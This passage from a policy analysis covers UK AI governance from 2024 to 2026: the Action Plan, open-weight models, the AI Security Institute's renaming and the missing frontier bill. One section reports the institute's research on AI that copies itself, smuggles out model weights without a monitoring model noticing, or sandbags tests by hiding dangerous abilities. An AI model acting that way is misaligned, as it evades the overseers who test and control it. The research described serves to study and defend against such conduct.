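By the election on 4 July 2024, the main measures stood as follows.

| Measure | What it meant for a company publishing weights | Standing in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data protection, consumer and competition law | General duties that did not depend on how dangerous a model's abilities were | Binding |
| *Emerging processes*, 2023 | Consider the risks and start with reversible releases | Voluntary guidance |
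| Government testing agreed at Bletchley | Give AISI access to new models | Voluntary |
| Duties on developers of highly capable models | Possibly a compulsory risk assessment before release | Ministers had made a case but introduced no bill |
| Permits or licences | Possibly official approval before release | Under exploration |
| Controls on open release above a capability threshold | Possibly a bar on publishing some weights | A question for expert talks |
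| The Lords committee's mandatory tests | Compulsory testing of high-risk models | A recommendation that ministers had not put into law |
| Seoul commitments | No release if risks exceed the company's own thresholds | Voluntary, with safety frameworks due by the French summit in February 2025 |

Only the general laws were binding, and none of them required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. Ministers had also raised the possibility of a code of practice for AI cyber security, but it was about protecting models from attack rather than testing them for dangerous abilities.

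Sunak called the election on 22 May, the day after the companies signed at Seoul and before the summer talks on open release were due. Labour promised legislation that July. It inherited the February questions, which it could choose not to pursue, but no ban on publishing powerful models, no licensing scheme and no published draft of either.

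## How far did the 2025 growth agenda embrace open models?

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the UK government published on 13 January 2025, was Matt Clifford's advice to ministers. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote in its foreword that commissioning it had been one of his first acts in office, though Starmer also took credit for the commission. The law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *What is the impact of the new “AI Opportunities Action Plan”* describes Clifford as a technology entrepreneur and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. He had also helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, so he knew the arguments about dangerous models well.

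The first of the Plan's three parts has 30 recommendations about what an AI industry needs, such as computing power, data, skilled people and suitable regulation. The second has 19 about getting public services and businesses to use AI. The third has only one, for a new unit called UK Sovereign AI that would help to build British companies at the frontier. Clifford thought the risks of investing too little in AI were much greater than those of investing too much. For the third part, he wanted an approach closer to that of Japan's trade ministry in the 1960s than to the free market.

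Ministers replied the same day in a separate document. In it, the UK government agreed outright to 47 of the 50 recommendations. It agreed only in part to a licensed collection of British media for training AI (13) and to new visa routes for graduates (21), and it left copyright reform (24) to a consultation. Starmer also made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities, so the author of the Plan went on to help carry it out. (He later took a post at Anthropic.)

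### Code, models and weights

People used "open source" for three different policies in 2025.

- **Publishing government code.** Officials write a program and put it online so that a council, a charity or another country can reuse it. The program may not contain an AI model at all.
- **Using open-weight models.** A department downloads a model that somebody else has already published and runs it on machines it controls.
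- **Approving the unrestricted release of frontier weights.** Ministers accept that a company may publish its most capable model whatever the safety tests find.

A government can do any of these without the others. It could publish all the code for a program that sends every request to OpenAI. It could also run Meta's Llama on a secure internal system while drafting a law against publishing much more capable models.

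The AI Opportunities Action Plan mentions open source in three recommendations, each time referring to software that the government makes or buys. The table covers these and every recommendation on safety, AISI or national security. It also includes recommendation 46, because ministers mentioned open source in their response to it.

| No. | What Clifford recommended | How ministers answered |
|---|---|---|
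| 5 | Reduce the security risks of AI infrastructure, partly by working with the intelligence agencies | Agreed, with details to follow in a compute strategy |
| 7 | Choose at least five public data sets to open to AI researchers, weighing national security, privacy and ethics | Agreed, with details to follow |
| 20 | Recruit a few elite researchers, some of them perhaps for AISI | Agreed |
| 23 | Support and expand AISI, and clarify quickly how frontier models will be regulated | Agreed, and promised to consult on a law and put AISI on a statutory footing |
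| 26 | Have departments tell regulators to enable safe AI innovation | Agreed |
| 29 | Expand AISI's research grants and build tools that check whether AI systems work as claimed | Agreed to seek more money |
| 34 | Decide consistently when to build or buy AI, and support open-source solutions "where appropriate" | Agreed to write a framework, without mentioning open source |
| 42 | Require government systems to work together, with reusable code and open-sourcing where possible | Agreed to open-source code "whenever appropriate" |
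| 45 | Share guidance, case studies and open-source solutions through an AI Knowledge Hub | Agreed to pilot the hub |
| 46 | Find some quick wins within three months | Agreed, and promised to open-source one or two public-sector tools |
| 50 | Create UK Sovereign AI, which would also bring frontier companies together with the national security community | Agreed |

The promise on code was hardly new. Ministers made it "in line with the Technology Code of Practice", whose rules for departments already included publishing their code and using open-source software.

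Clifford did not mention open-weight models, though the subject would have fit in several places. He wanted public computing centres to use a range of hardware suppliers to avoid being locked in to one vendor (2), but he did not apply this argument to the models run on that hardware. He asked for systems that could handle tens or hundreds of millions of exchanges with citizens (41), but did not say whether the models should be open or closed. His advice on opening up government data (7 to 9) would help people who train models, whether or not they publish the results.

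Starmer came a little closer to embracing open models at the launch. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) called Mistral "one of the champions of open source" and was pleased that it had announced a British office. He had just said similar things about OpenAI and Anthropic, so this was mostly pride in attracting companies. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), ends with praise from 22 companies and other organisations. Neither Meta nor Mistral is among them, and nobody quoted there mentions open source.

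### Did "safety" disappear?

A hand count gives a rough idea of the emphasis. It covers the main text and headings of the Plan, the response and the UK government's January 2026 progress report, but not contents pages, footnotes or web addresses.

| Term | Action Plan | Response | Progress report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, in any form | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Open-weight or open model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
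| Safety | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| AISI, as an abbreviation | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| National security | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The response's word counts are somewhat inflated because ministers repeated each recommendation before answering it. Counts like these also don't measure how seriously anyone meant the words.

In February 2025, TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reported that the government's Plan for Change, "released in January 2025", never mentioned "harm", "safety" or "threat". TechRadar credited the observation to the technology news site TechCrunch.

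The claim doesn't fit the UK government's *Plan for Change*, a general programme covering hospital waiting lists, housebuilding and policing, published on 5 December 2024. In it, ministers promised to "prevent harm, deter and disrupt threats" in a passage on national security, and wrote about reducing serious harm in another on crime. The claim doesn't fit the Action Plan either. The word "safety" appears there 14 times, once in Kyle's foreword and 13 times in Clifford's text. Clifford also used "threat" once, about software that detects threats.

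The description does fit the launch press release. TechRadar described a document in which ministers wanted to mainline AI into the country's veins, a phrase from the release. Officials used none of the three words in the government's own part of the text, and "safety" appears once, in a quotation from the head of Salesforce in Britain. So the journalists were probably right about how ministers were selling the policy, but attributed it to the wrong document.

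A milder complaint, that the Action Plan gave safety little emphasis, is easier to defend. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described the plan as "scarcely mentioning safety". Four days after the launch, Hersey (2025) wrote in *UK's plan for AI-led change leaves regulatory future less clear* that safety and the legislation associated with it seemed to have become lower priorities. Hersey was right about the emphasis. Most of what Clifford says about frontier safety is in recommendation 23, and four of his 13 uses of the word "safety" are in references to AISI as a safety institute.

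But recommendation 23 was substantive. Clifford wanted AISI to keep growing, and he called it "essential to act quickly" on the rules for frontier models. He also wanted any new rules to preserve the trust and collaboration that AISI had built up. A badly designed law might make companies less willing to let AISI test their unreleased models. In response, ministers went further than Clifford had asked by promising to consult on legislation about "critical risks" from the next generation of models, but they have still not introduced the bill.

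The meaning of "national security" had changed more than the meaning of "safety". In 2023 officials wrote about what a criminal or a terrorist might do with a model. In the Plan, Clifford expected AI to be a dominant factor in national security by 2029 and treated national champions at the frontier as a possible pillar of it. His other references to security were mostly about protecting data centres, choosing which data to release and introducing companies to the intelligence agencies. He mentioned "the most significant risks presented by AI" without naming any. He did not discuss biological weapons or AI-assisted hacking, or explain why Britain had founded a safety institute.

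### The models behind Humphrey

The software the government built for itself is better evidence of its enthusiasm for open models than the language it used. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of engineers inside DSIT, built tools for civil servants, including a bundle called Humphrey. In June 2025, Woutersen (2025) reported in *UK government AI uses models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic* that Humphrey depended on those three companies, whose leading models are closed. DSIT's transparency records show how this worked in two of the tools.

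Redbox is an assistant for civil servants, much like ChatGPT. It sends a user's question or document to the model they pick and displays the answer. According to DSIT's *Redbox*, about 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, No 10 and DSIT were using it in February 2025, and some 150 more joined each week. They could choose among versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini. The code was on GitHub for anyone to copy, but i.AI had deliberately made Redbox "the thinnest possible wrapper" around other companies' models. A council that copied it would still need an account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

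Consult sorts the public's replies to government consultations. It sends the replies to a model in batches to identify which ones support the proposal, what themes come up and which themes belong together. Then it assigns each reply to the themes that fit. i.AI published the code for both Consult and ThemeFinder, the package that does the sorting. For the model, i.AI used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

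DSIT's *Consult* includes an evaluation in which two policy advisers and the software each labelled 200 replies to each of three questions. The software matched the themes a senior adviser had supplied as correct answers 62% of the time, against 70–73% for the two human labellers, who agreed with each other only 62% of the time. The software took three minutes instead of six hours and was 400 times cheaper. i.AI had also tried BERTopic, an open-source program for finding topics in text, but users found its topics hard to understand and could not easily steer it. The record doesn't mention a trial of an open-weight language model, which would have been a fairer comparison.

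DSIT officials listed the opacity of closed models as a risk, because it is difficult to explain how the model reached a conclusion, and they worried that the model might reproduce biases from its training data. They dealt with both problems by having people check the results. An open-weight model would have let engineers inspect the weights, though even then it is hard to explain why a large model gave a particular answer.

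The Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping* records 38 live consultations across ten departments during the Consult pilot, and officials plan to offer Consult to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing.

### Meta's fellowship

Ministers' warmest words for open-weight models came in July 2025, when they launched an Open-Source AI Fellowship. Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to place experts with i.AI for a year. According to the UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the fellows would concentrate on open-source models "like Meta's Llama 3.5" and publish what they built. (Meta never released a Llama 3.5. City AM's *Meta-backed fellowship puts open source in the firing line* gave the example as Llama 4, which did exist.)

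The government endorsed the use of open-weight models and gave practical reasons for it. Fellows might build a translation tool for national security work, where documents must never leave secure machines, or an assistant for paramedics or NHS staff that works through a power cut or network failure. A service that has to contact a company's data centre for every answer would be useless during such an outage, and might be forbidden for national security work.

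Kyle, however, blurred the difference between tools with public code and open-weight models. He offered Caddy as proof of what "open AI tools" could do. Caddy finds guidance for call-centre staff while they are on the phone, and in early tests on 1,000 calls at the charity Citizens Advice it could halve response times. The government published its code on the day it announced the fellowship. Caddy's success shows that a useful tool can have public code, but it isn't evidence about open-weight models because the announcement doesn't name the model Caddy used.

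The fellows started in January 2026. TechInformed listed academics from Surrey, King's College London, York and Manchester, and a data scientist from the Turing Institute. In the same announcement, the UK government said that Anthropic would help it build assistants to give job seekers career advice, so ministers were evidently willing to use both kinds of supplier.

The fellowship was also very small, and the money came from Meta, whose models it promoted. Meta did not hide its motive. In *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK's Best AI Talent*, Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, claimed that open-source models could help unlock up to £45 billion in public-sector productivity gains. Ministers used the same figure in their own announcement. Neither Kaplan nor the ministers explained how much of it depended on the models being open.

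### Partners and national champions

The larger sums went to British AI companies in general. Clifford had wanted UK Sovereign AI to invest in firms, form joint ventures, find them data and computing power, and persuade founders to move to Britain. In return, the country would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. The UK government accepted the proposal in January 2025, and a year later it had committed up to £500 million to the body, now called the Sovereign AI Unit. James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital was to chair the unit, which would begin a new phase in April 2026.

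"Sovereign" here meant British rather than open, and none of the official papers requires a company to publish its weights to receive support. The unit's early projects were modest and scientific. It gave public computing time to MACE, a University of Cambridge model that simulates materials, and £8 million to a consortium assembling data for drug discovery. MACE's developers have published weights for earlier versions, so the government has helped at least one group that works openly. But a materials model raises few of the questions that a general-purpose model does.

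If the unit invests in model developers, as Clifford wanted, it will have a financial interest in their making money, which is harder when they give their models away. Mistral has attracted investors while publishing many of its models, so it can be done. Still, it is unclear why the managers of a sovereign AI fund would favour open weights.

Meanwhile, ministers were signing agreements with closed-model companies. They signed one with Anthropic in February 2025, which *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) called a major deal, and had others with OpenAI and Google Cloud by September. *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (The Citizens, 2025), a campaign group's critique, argued that relying on American suppliers contradicted the government's talk of technological sovereignty. It overstated its case by saying that £14 billion of investment promised with the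 Action Plan came from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The launch press release attributes the money to Vantage Data Centres, Nscale and Kyndryl, and Nscale is British. The critique's complaint about dependence is stronger. Redbox users could switch between three suppliers, which protects the government if one raises its prices, but all three were American.

The UK government's January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, lists 38 of the 50 actions as met. It describes £240 million for AISI, more than 100 researchers there, tests of 30 frontier models, and a new commercial strategy that gives priority to buying AI from the market. It doesn't mention open-source models or the Meta fellowship, which started that month. These omissions suggest that open models were not central to the growth agenda.

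### What ministers actually endorsed

In its formal response to recommendation 42 of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government committed to publishing its code, and i.AI did so with Redbox, Consult, ThemeFinder and Caddy.

They endorsed using open-weight models in a more limited way. The evidence is the fellowship, the public statements that went with it and a sensible list of jobs that suit such models. But the two Humphrey tools with published records both ran on closed models, and the government's biggest partnerships were with companies that sell access to their models. The use of open models looks like an experiment alongside a mainly closed system.

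There is no evidence that ministers approved the unrestricted release of frontier weights. Clifford did not recommend it, and Starmer did not propose it when he praised Mistral. When ministers promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models, they made no exception for open ones. They did not say they would restrict such releases either. The questions their predecessors had raised in February 2024, about which capabilities might justify limits on open release, do not appear in the Plan or the response. In practice, Meta was almost as free to release its models as it would have been with explicit approval, because no British law prevented it.

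### The case for using them

Supporters of open models usually start with cost. The government said open-source models "could reduce costs to the taxpayer" when departments use AI widely, but gave no cost comparison. The Consult evaluation suggests that model fees were not the main obstacle, since a closed model was already 400 times cheaper than the human labellers. Fees would matter more for the systems Clifford had in mind, which would handle hundreds of millions of exchanges. For those, a smaller model run in-house might save a good deal even after paying for hardware and engineers.

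Control of data is a better argument, at least for secret work. For ordinary documents, DSIT accepted commercial arrangements. It let civil servants put material marked up to "official sensitive" into Redbox, and recorded that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could see the consultation data that Consult sent through Azure. Those assurances depend on contracts and the supplier's security. A model on an isolated government machine doesn't require the same trust, which is presumably why national security translation was one of the first examples officials gave for the fellowship.

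Kyle hoped the fellows would develop "sovereign capabilities" in national security and critical infrastructure. Llama, like GPT-4o, is made by an American company, so the fellows could keep the version they had but could not be sure of getting its successor. If the best replacement were Chinese, officials might not want to build a national security tool on it.

British start-ups could build products on published government code as well as on open-weight models. Clifford wanted officials to design their purchasing with start-ups in mind (34). But i.AI offered Consult to departments free, partly so that they would stop paying outside suppliers, whose bills for analysing consultations could reach millions of pounds a year. Small British firms that sell such analysis might lose business as a result.

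### Security objections in January 2025

Critics of the Plan often raised security, but rarely in connection with open weights. One critic, writing in Just Security, objected to the "unbridled determination" to spread AI through the country and raised concerns about the privacy of sensitive data, data centres' use of energy and water, and who would be accountable "when things go horribly wrong". The same critic thought the government understood responsible AI too narrowly, as a matter of AI safety, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that safety had vanished.

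Ministers partly addressed privacy. Clifford had suggested creating artificial versions of highly sensitive data sets (7), and ministers, in their response, promised "strong privacy-preserving safeguards" for the planned National Data Library. They said less about accountability. Clifford had floated a central body that could license trials of AI products, override the usual regulators and take on liability for the risks (28). This would settle who pays when a trial goes wrong, but it would also take away the usual regulators' power to stop one.

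Mike Beck, chief information security officer of the British cyber security company Darktrace, praised the Plan in the launch press release. He also wrote that a more digitised public sector needed to be secure, and looked to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect data and AI infrastructure. In November 2026, Burnham was still promising to pass that bill. On hardware, DSIT, AISI and the NCSC set up a research programme on secure computing systems for AI, which the government reported as progress a year after the Plan.

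None of this deals with the 2023 warning that nobody can recall a published model. The government could reasonably have replied that its own use of Llama did not make misuse any easier, because Meta had already published the weights. The danger comes from the original release, over which i.AI had no influence.

That reply is sound for the models available in 2025, but it leaves out the effect on Meta. Joel Kaplan hoped the fellows would "show just how valuable open-source AI can be to governments", and having governments as users would strengthen Meta's case against limits on its next release. A department that had built an emergency service on Llama would also want Meta to keep publishing improved versions. Ministers launched the fellowship without saying which capabilities would make a future Llama too dangerous to publish, though they could have said this and still accepted Meta's money.

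## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed?

A month after the Action Plan, British ministers made two decisions in one week that many people saw as the end of the approach Britain had taken at the Bletchley summit. On 11 February 2025 they declined to sign the declaration at the international AI summit in Paris. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

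### The declaration Britain would not sign

France had given its AI Action Summit a much broader agenda than Bletchley's. The declaration, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), covers digital divides, jobs, energy, market concentration and the needs of developing countries. Leaders praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits in a short paragraph on trust and safety, but did not mention weapons, cyber attacks or national security. They did mention open models, which the Bletchley signatories had avoided. One of their three principles was to find solutions "focusing on open AI models", subject to each country's own rules. Fifty-eight countries signed the declaration, including China, France and India, as did the EU and the African Union Commission, but Britain and the United States did not.

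Downing Street complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesperson said the decision not to sign wasn't about the US. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cyber security at the same summit. Five months later, in reply to a question in the Lords, Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated both complaints almost word for word. She did not identify any passage the government objected to.

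The complaint about national security is fair, since the declaration omits the subject, but it is a strange reason for refusing to sign, because Britain could have signed and said separately what was missing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners, so at least one supporter saw a connection to the US that Downing Street denied. Nobody in government cited the passage on open models as a reason.

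JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke in Paris on the day of the refusal. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Axios quoted him saying that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) reports that he also said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He directed much of his criticism at the EU, where he thought excessive caution was stifling innovation and encouraging censorship.

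### What Kyle announced in Munich

In a statement to Axios that week, Kyle called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". His speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was darker. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but described state-sponsored hackers who used AI to write malicious code and criminals who stole $25 million with live deepfakes on a video call. He reported the institute's finding that AI models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024. The institute's testers had also found ways around the safeguards of every model they tried.

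He went on to say that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Although he had taken "safety" out of the institute's name, this was stronger language than his department, DSIT, had used before the Bletchley summit in 2023, when it called the risk hypothetical and hotly disputed.

On 24 February Kyle (2025) explained the changes in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, and ministers made a written statement to both Houses of Parliament titled "AI Security Institute". The letter, statement, speech and press release together set out the new remit.

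| Area of work | What ministers announced |
|---|---|
| Crime | Added: a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, with AI-made images of child sexual abuse among its subjects |
| Science with military uses | Added: work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on what frontier models can do |
| Models from abroad | Added: a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed |
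| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks | Kept, as central subjects |
| Loss of control | Kept, in the speech, letter and statement, though the press release omits it |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Outside the remit, with other DSIT programmes dealing with bias |

The omission from the press release probably explains why Meyer, whose article first appeared hours before Kyle's speech in Munich, wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of AI running amok. Kyle made clear in the speech that it still was.

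The government was inconsistent about how much was changing. Its press release said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. By 24 February ministers had settled on the position that the work was not changing, and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

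Bias was part of the institute's job, though it may never have been a large part. Meyer pointed out that Sunak had asked the institute to look at whether AI could manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport or emergency services used it. The institute had also invited researchers to apply for grants on these subjects.

### "Open or closed"

Kyle's instruction about foreign models is the part of the announcement most relevant to open release. A few weeks earlier DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Kyle opened his speech with DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI could surprise people. He said American companies had led the way in taking security seriously, but that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". That wording didn't single out any country, though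 he probably had China mainly in mind.

The instruction was not entirely new. Ilott and Leung had already written in *Our First Year*, the institute's account of its work up to November 2024, that staff regularly evaluated publicly available models. The instruction also gave the institute no new powers, so findings about a published model would still come too late to affect its release.

Kyle added that the government could not discuss the results publicly and would share them with allies. This secrecy is sensible if the results describe how to get a model to help with a weapon, but it also means that a British hospital deciding whether to run a Chinese model would learn nothing directly from the tests. He also promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access", so a model could do badly and still be sold or offered as a free download.

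The stated purpose of testing has changed more since Sunak's time than the list of subjects has. In February 2024 ministers suggested that test results might affect how a company was allowed to deploy a model. Kyle described testing as urgent scientific work whose results would help the government understand risks and work with companies on them.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The government announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release. The new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, negotiated it. The two sides would share ideas on how AI could improve public services and aid scientific discovery. According to Meyer, the government also planned to draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, an analysis of anonymised conversations with the company's Claude models that shows what kinds of work people use them for. The government mentioned no money in the announcement,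 and ministers said they wanted similar agreements with other companies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company would keep working with the institute on evaluating what its models could do. So the government was becoming a closer commercial partner of a company whose models it tested, and it announced this on the day it promised a harder focus on security. The arrangement helps the testers, since a company that wants government business has a reason to keep giving them access. Beaumont (2025) recorded in *Our 2025 year in review* that the government's agreements to date with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute.

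### The institute before and after

If the rename was a promotion for security work, the budget did not show it at first. DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26, the financial year that began a few weeks after the Munich speech, and called this "continued investment". In October 2025 DSIT (2025) planned £60 million for each of the following four years, enough "to maintain current operations". These four years make up the £240 million that ministers later cited as progress on the Action Plan. The annual figure was about 9% lower before inflation, at a time when DSIT expected its research budget as a whole to grow in real terms. (DSIT did warn that the plans were only a guide.)

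The substantial increase in funding came twenty months after the rename, under a different prime minister. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, as much as DSIT had planned to give it over two years.

The staff figures are harder to compare because officials counted different people each time. In 2023 DSIT had 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, according to a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament. In February 2024 *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024) gave a joint figure of roughly 200 officials for the institute and DSIT's AI policy directorate, many of whom were not researchers. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff. These figures can't show whether hiring sped up or slowed down after February 2025,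 but the institute was not being wound down.

The institute's leadership moved closer to the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. But the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from the AI laboratories, and the advisory board includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle cited Bengio's international report on AI safety as a warning that models themselves could become a source of danger.

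Testing continued at about the same pace. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models tested in the institute's first year, and Beaumont gave a total of more than 30 by December 2025. That total is cumulative, so it works out at roughly as many models in the second year as in the first, although he presented it as a record. Publication of results improved. The institute's first public results, in 2024, covered five models, all of which remained highly vulnerable to basic tricks for getting round their safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. In December 2025 the institute published trends from two years of testing, and in 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of a named model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

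### Research on losing control

The clearest evidence about the remit is the research agenda the institute published in May 2025. Before the rename, Ilott and Leung had listed tests for cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could help to make either medicines or weapons
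- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

The work on autonomous systems is about AI that escapes human control, with no criminal or terrorist necessarily involved. Researchers identified the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet and built 50 tasks to measure them. One task tests whether an AI system given an ordinary job can also smuggle out a model's weights without a second model noticing. The researchers were also working on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. A model might work out that it is being tested and hide a dangerous ability until after release, which would undermine the institute's other work.

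Another team at the AI Security Institute works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. A day after the agenda came out, the team wrote that no known technical safeguard was reliable for systems beyond human-level general intelligence. techUK (2025), a trade association, listed alignment and control among the institute's three research priorities, consistent with its official remit. In October 2025, a minister answering a question in the Lords about the institute still named autonomous systems as one of the most serious emerging risks.

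Funding for this research increased. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund of more than £15 million run by the AI Security Institute. By February 2026 the institute had raised the total to £27 million and chosen the first 60 projects. Some of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and other backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. AI companies are therefore helping to pay for research into whether their own products can be kept under control. It is reasonable to ask this of them, though a sceptic might want to know who chooses the projects.

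By comparison, the institute's Challenge Fund, which covers the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems, has £5 million and offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The larger fund covers the subject people most associate with the word "safety" in the institute's old name.

### A retreat from safety?

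Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said in a heading that AI safety was dead, and described the institute as now devoted to countering cyber threats. Meyer saw the change as part of a British strategy of aligning with Donald Trump, who had recently revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safeguards. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact had said after the Paris summit that Britain was risking its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI.

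The institute's work did not retreat after the renaming. It still covered chemical and biological risks alongside cyber attacks, and its research on loss of control expanded. The order of events and Kyle's language about growth made a retreat seem plausible. The people who saw one had a stronger case about the government's diplomacy, and they could have made more of Kyle's promise that tests would not keep anything off the market.

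### What happened to bias and other social harms

Birtwistle made the narrower complaint that the government appeared to be signalling that it no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority. He said a "more pared back approach" could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. Meyer asked who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply by the time he published.

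Kyle told Onwurah in his letter that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems work as they should. This answers Birtwistle only in part, because funding better methods, though useful, is not the same as having government scientists with early access to frontier models check them for discrimination.

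The institute gave other social harms more attention than Birtwistle feared, and Meyer was wrong to write that it was no longer watching societal risks. Its work on societal resilience, which was new in 2025, covers overreliance on AI, threats to jobs, and what happens when AI agents interact in financial markets. Its human influence team studies manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots, and Beaumont reported that the institute had published a study of AI persuasion in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants. The study's subject is very close to the manipulation of public opinion, a concern Meyer thought the institute had dropped.

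The February 2025 change is better described as a narrowing that left out discrimination than as a retreat. None of the six research areas covers whether a model treats people unfairly because of who they are.

### The objection from AI Now

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of large AI companies, objected for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), thought the partnership with the defence laboratory showed that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that this was itself a security risk, because hackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and an adversary might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate such problems, but warned that superficial checks could give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready".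 She also wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry.

Kyle described the defence work more narrowly, as assessing whether a model's scientific abilities could help someone do harm, which is different from approving a model for military use. The institute had also already addressed Khlaaf's worry that its tests could be taken as proof of safety. Ilott and Leung had written earlier that the tests were not safety certificates and that the institute never endorsed a model as safe. A defence official in a hurry might still treat a reassuring result as approval.

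The government's position on independence from industry was nearly the opposite of Khlaaf's. Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. He had little alternative, because British law does not require companies to hand over unreleased models. But Khlaaf's point still stands, because testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

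### Was it mostly a new label?

Kyle and Hogarth both presented the new name as a more accurate description of the institute's existing work. Some observers suspect the change was also meant to protect that work at a time when "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington. Kyle did not give this as a reason, so the evidence for it is circumstantial.

There is quite a good case that the renaming was meant to please the Trump administration. The institute had run several joint testing exercises with its American counterpart and depended on American companies for access to their unreleased models. Axios reported the British plan alongside efforts in Congress to replace the American AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The subjects the British government disowned also fit this explanation. There is little sign that the British institute had ever policed freedom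 of speech, yet Kyle told his Munich audience that it was not looking into it, three days after Vance had complained about AI and censorship. Bias was equally unwelcome to the administration, which was dismantling diversity programmes.

Other bodies soon dropped "safety" from their names too. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December the international network of safety institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change Beaumont described as a sign of commitment to evidence.

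The change was more than a relabelling, since Beaumont himself wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". A more likely explanation is that ministers wanted a name that suited both a growth policy and an American administration hostile to talk of safety, and gave up the work on bias, which they valued less than the rest. Research on loss of control continued under the new name, with more money from July 2025 and some of the same American companies among its funders.

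## Why has the frontier AI bill not appeared?

Labour made a more definite promise before the July 2024 election than Sunak's ministers ever had. Its manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In February 2024, Sunak's government had set five conditions for a new law. Matt Rodda, then Labour's shadow AI minister, complained at the time that ministers were "missing a plan to introduce legislation", PoliticsHome reported.

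Once in office, Labour softened its language. The government writes the King's Speech to set out the laws it plans for the coming session of Parliament. In the July 2024 speech, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. It did not name a bill or give a date.

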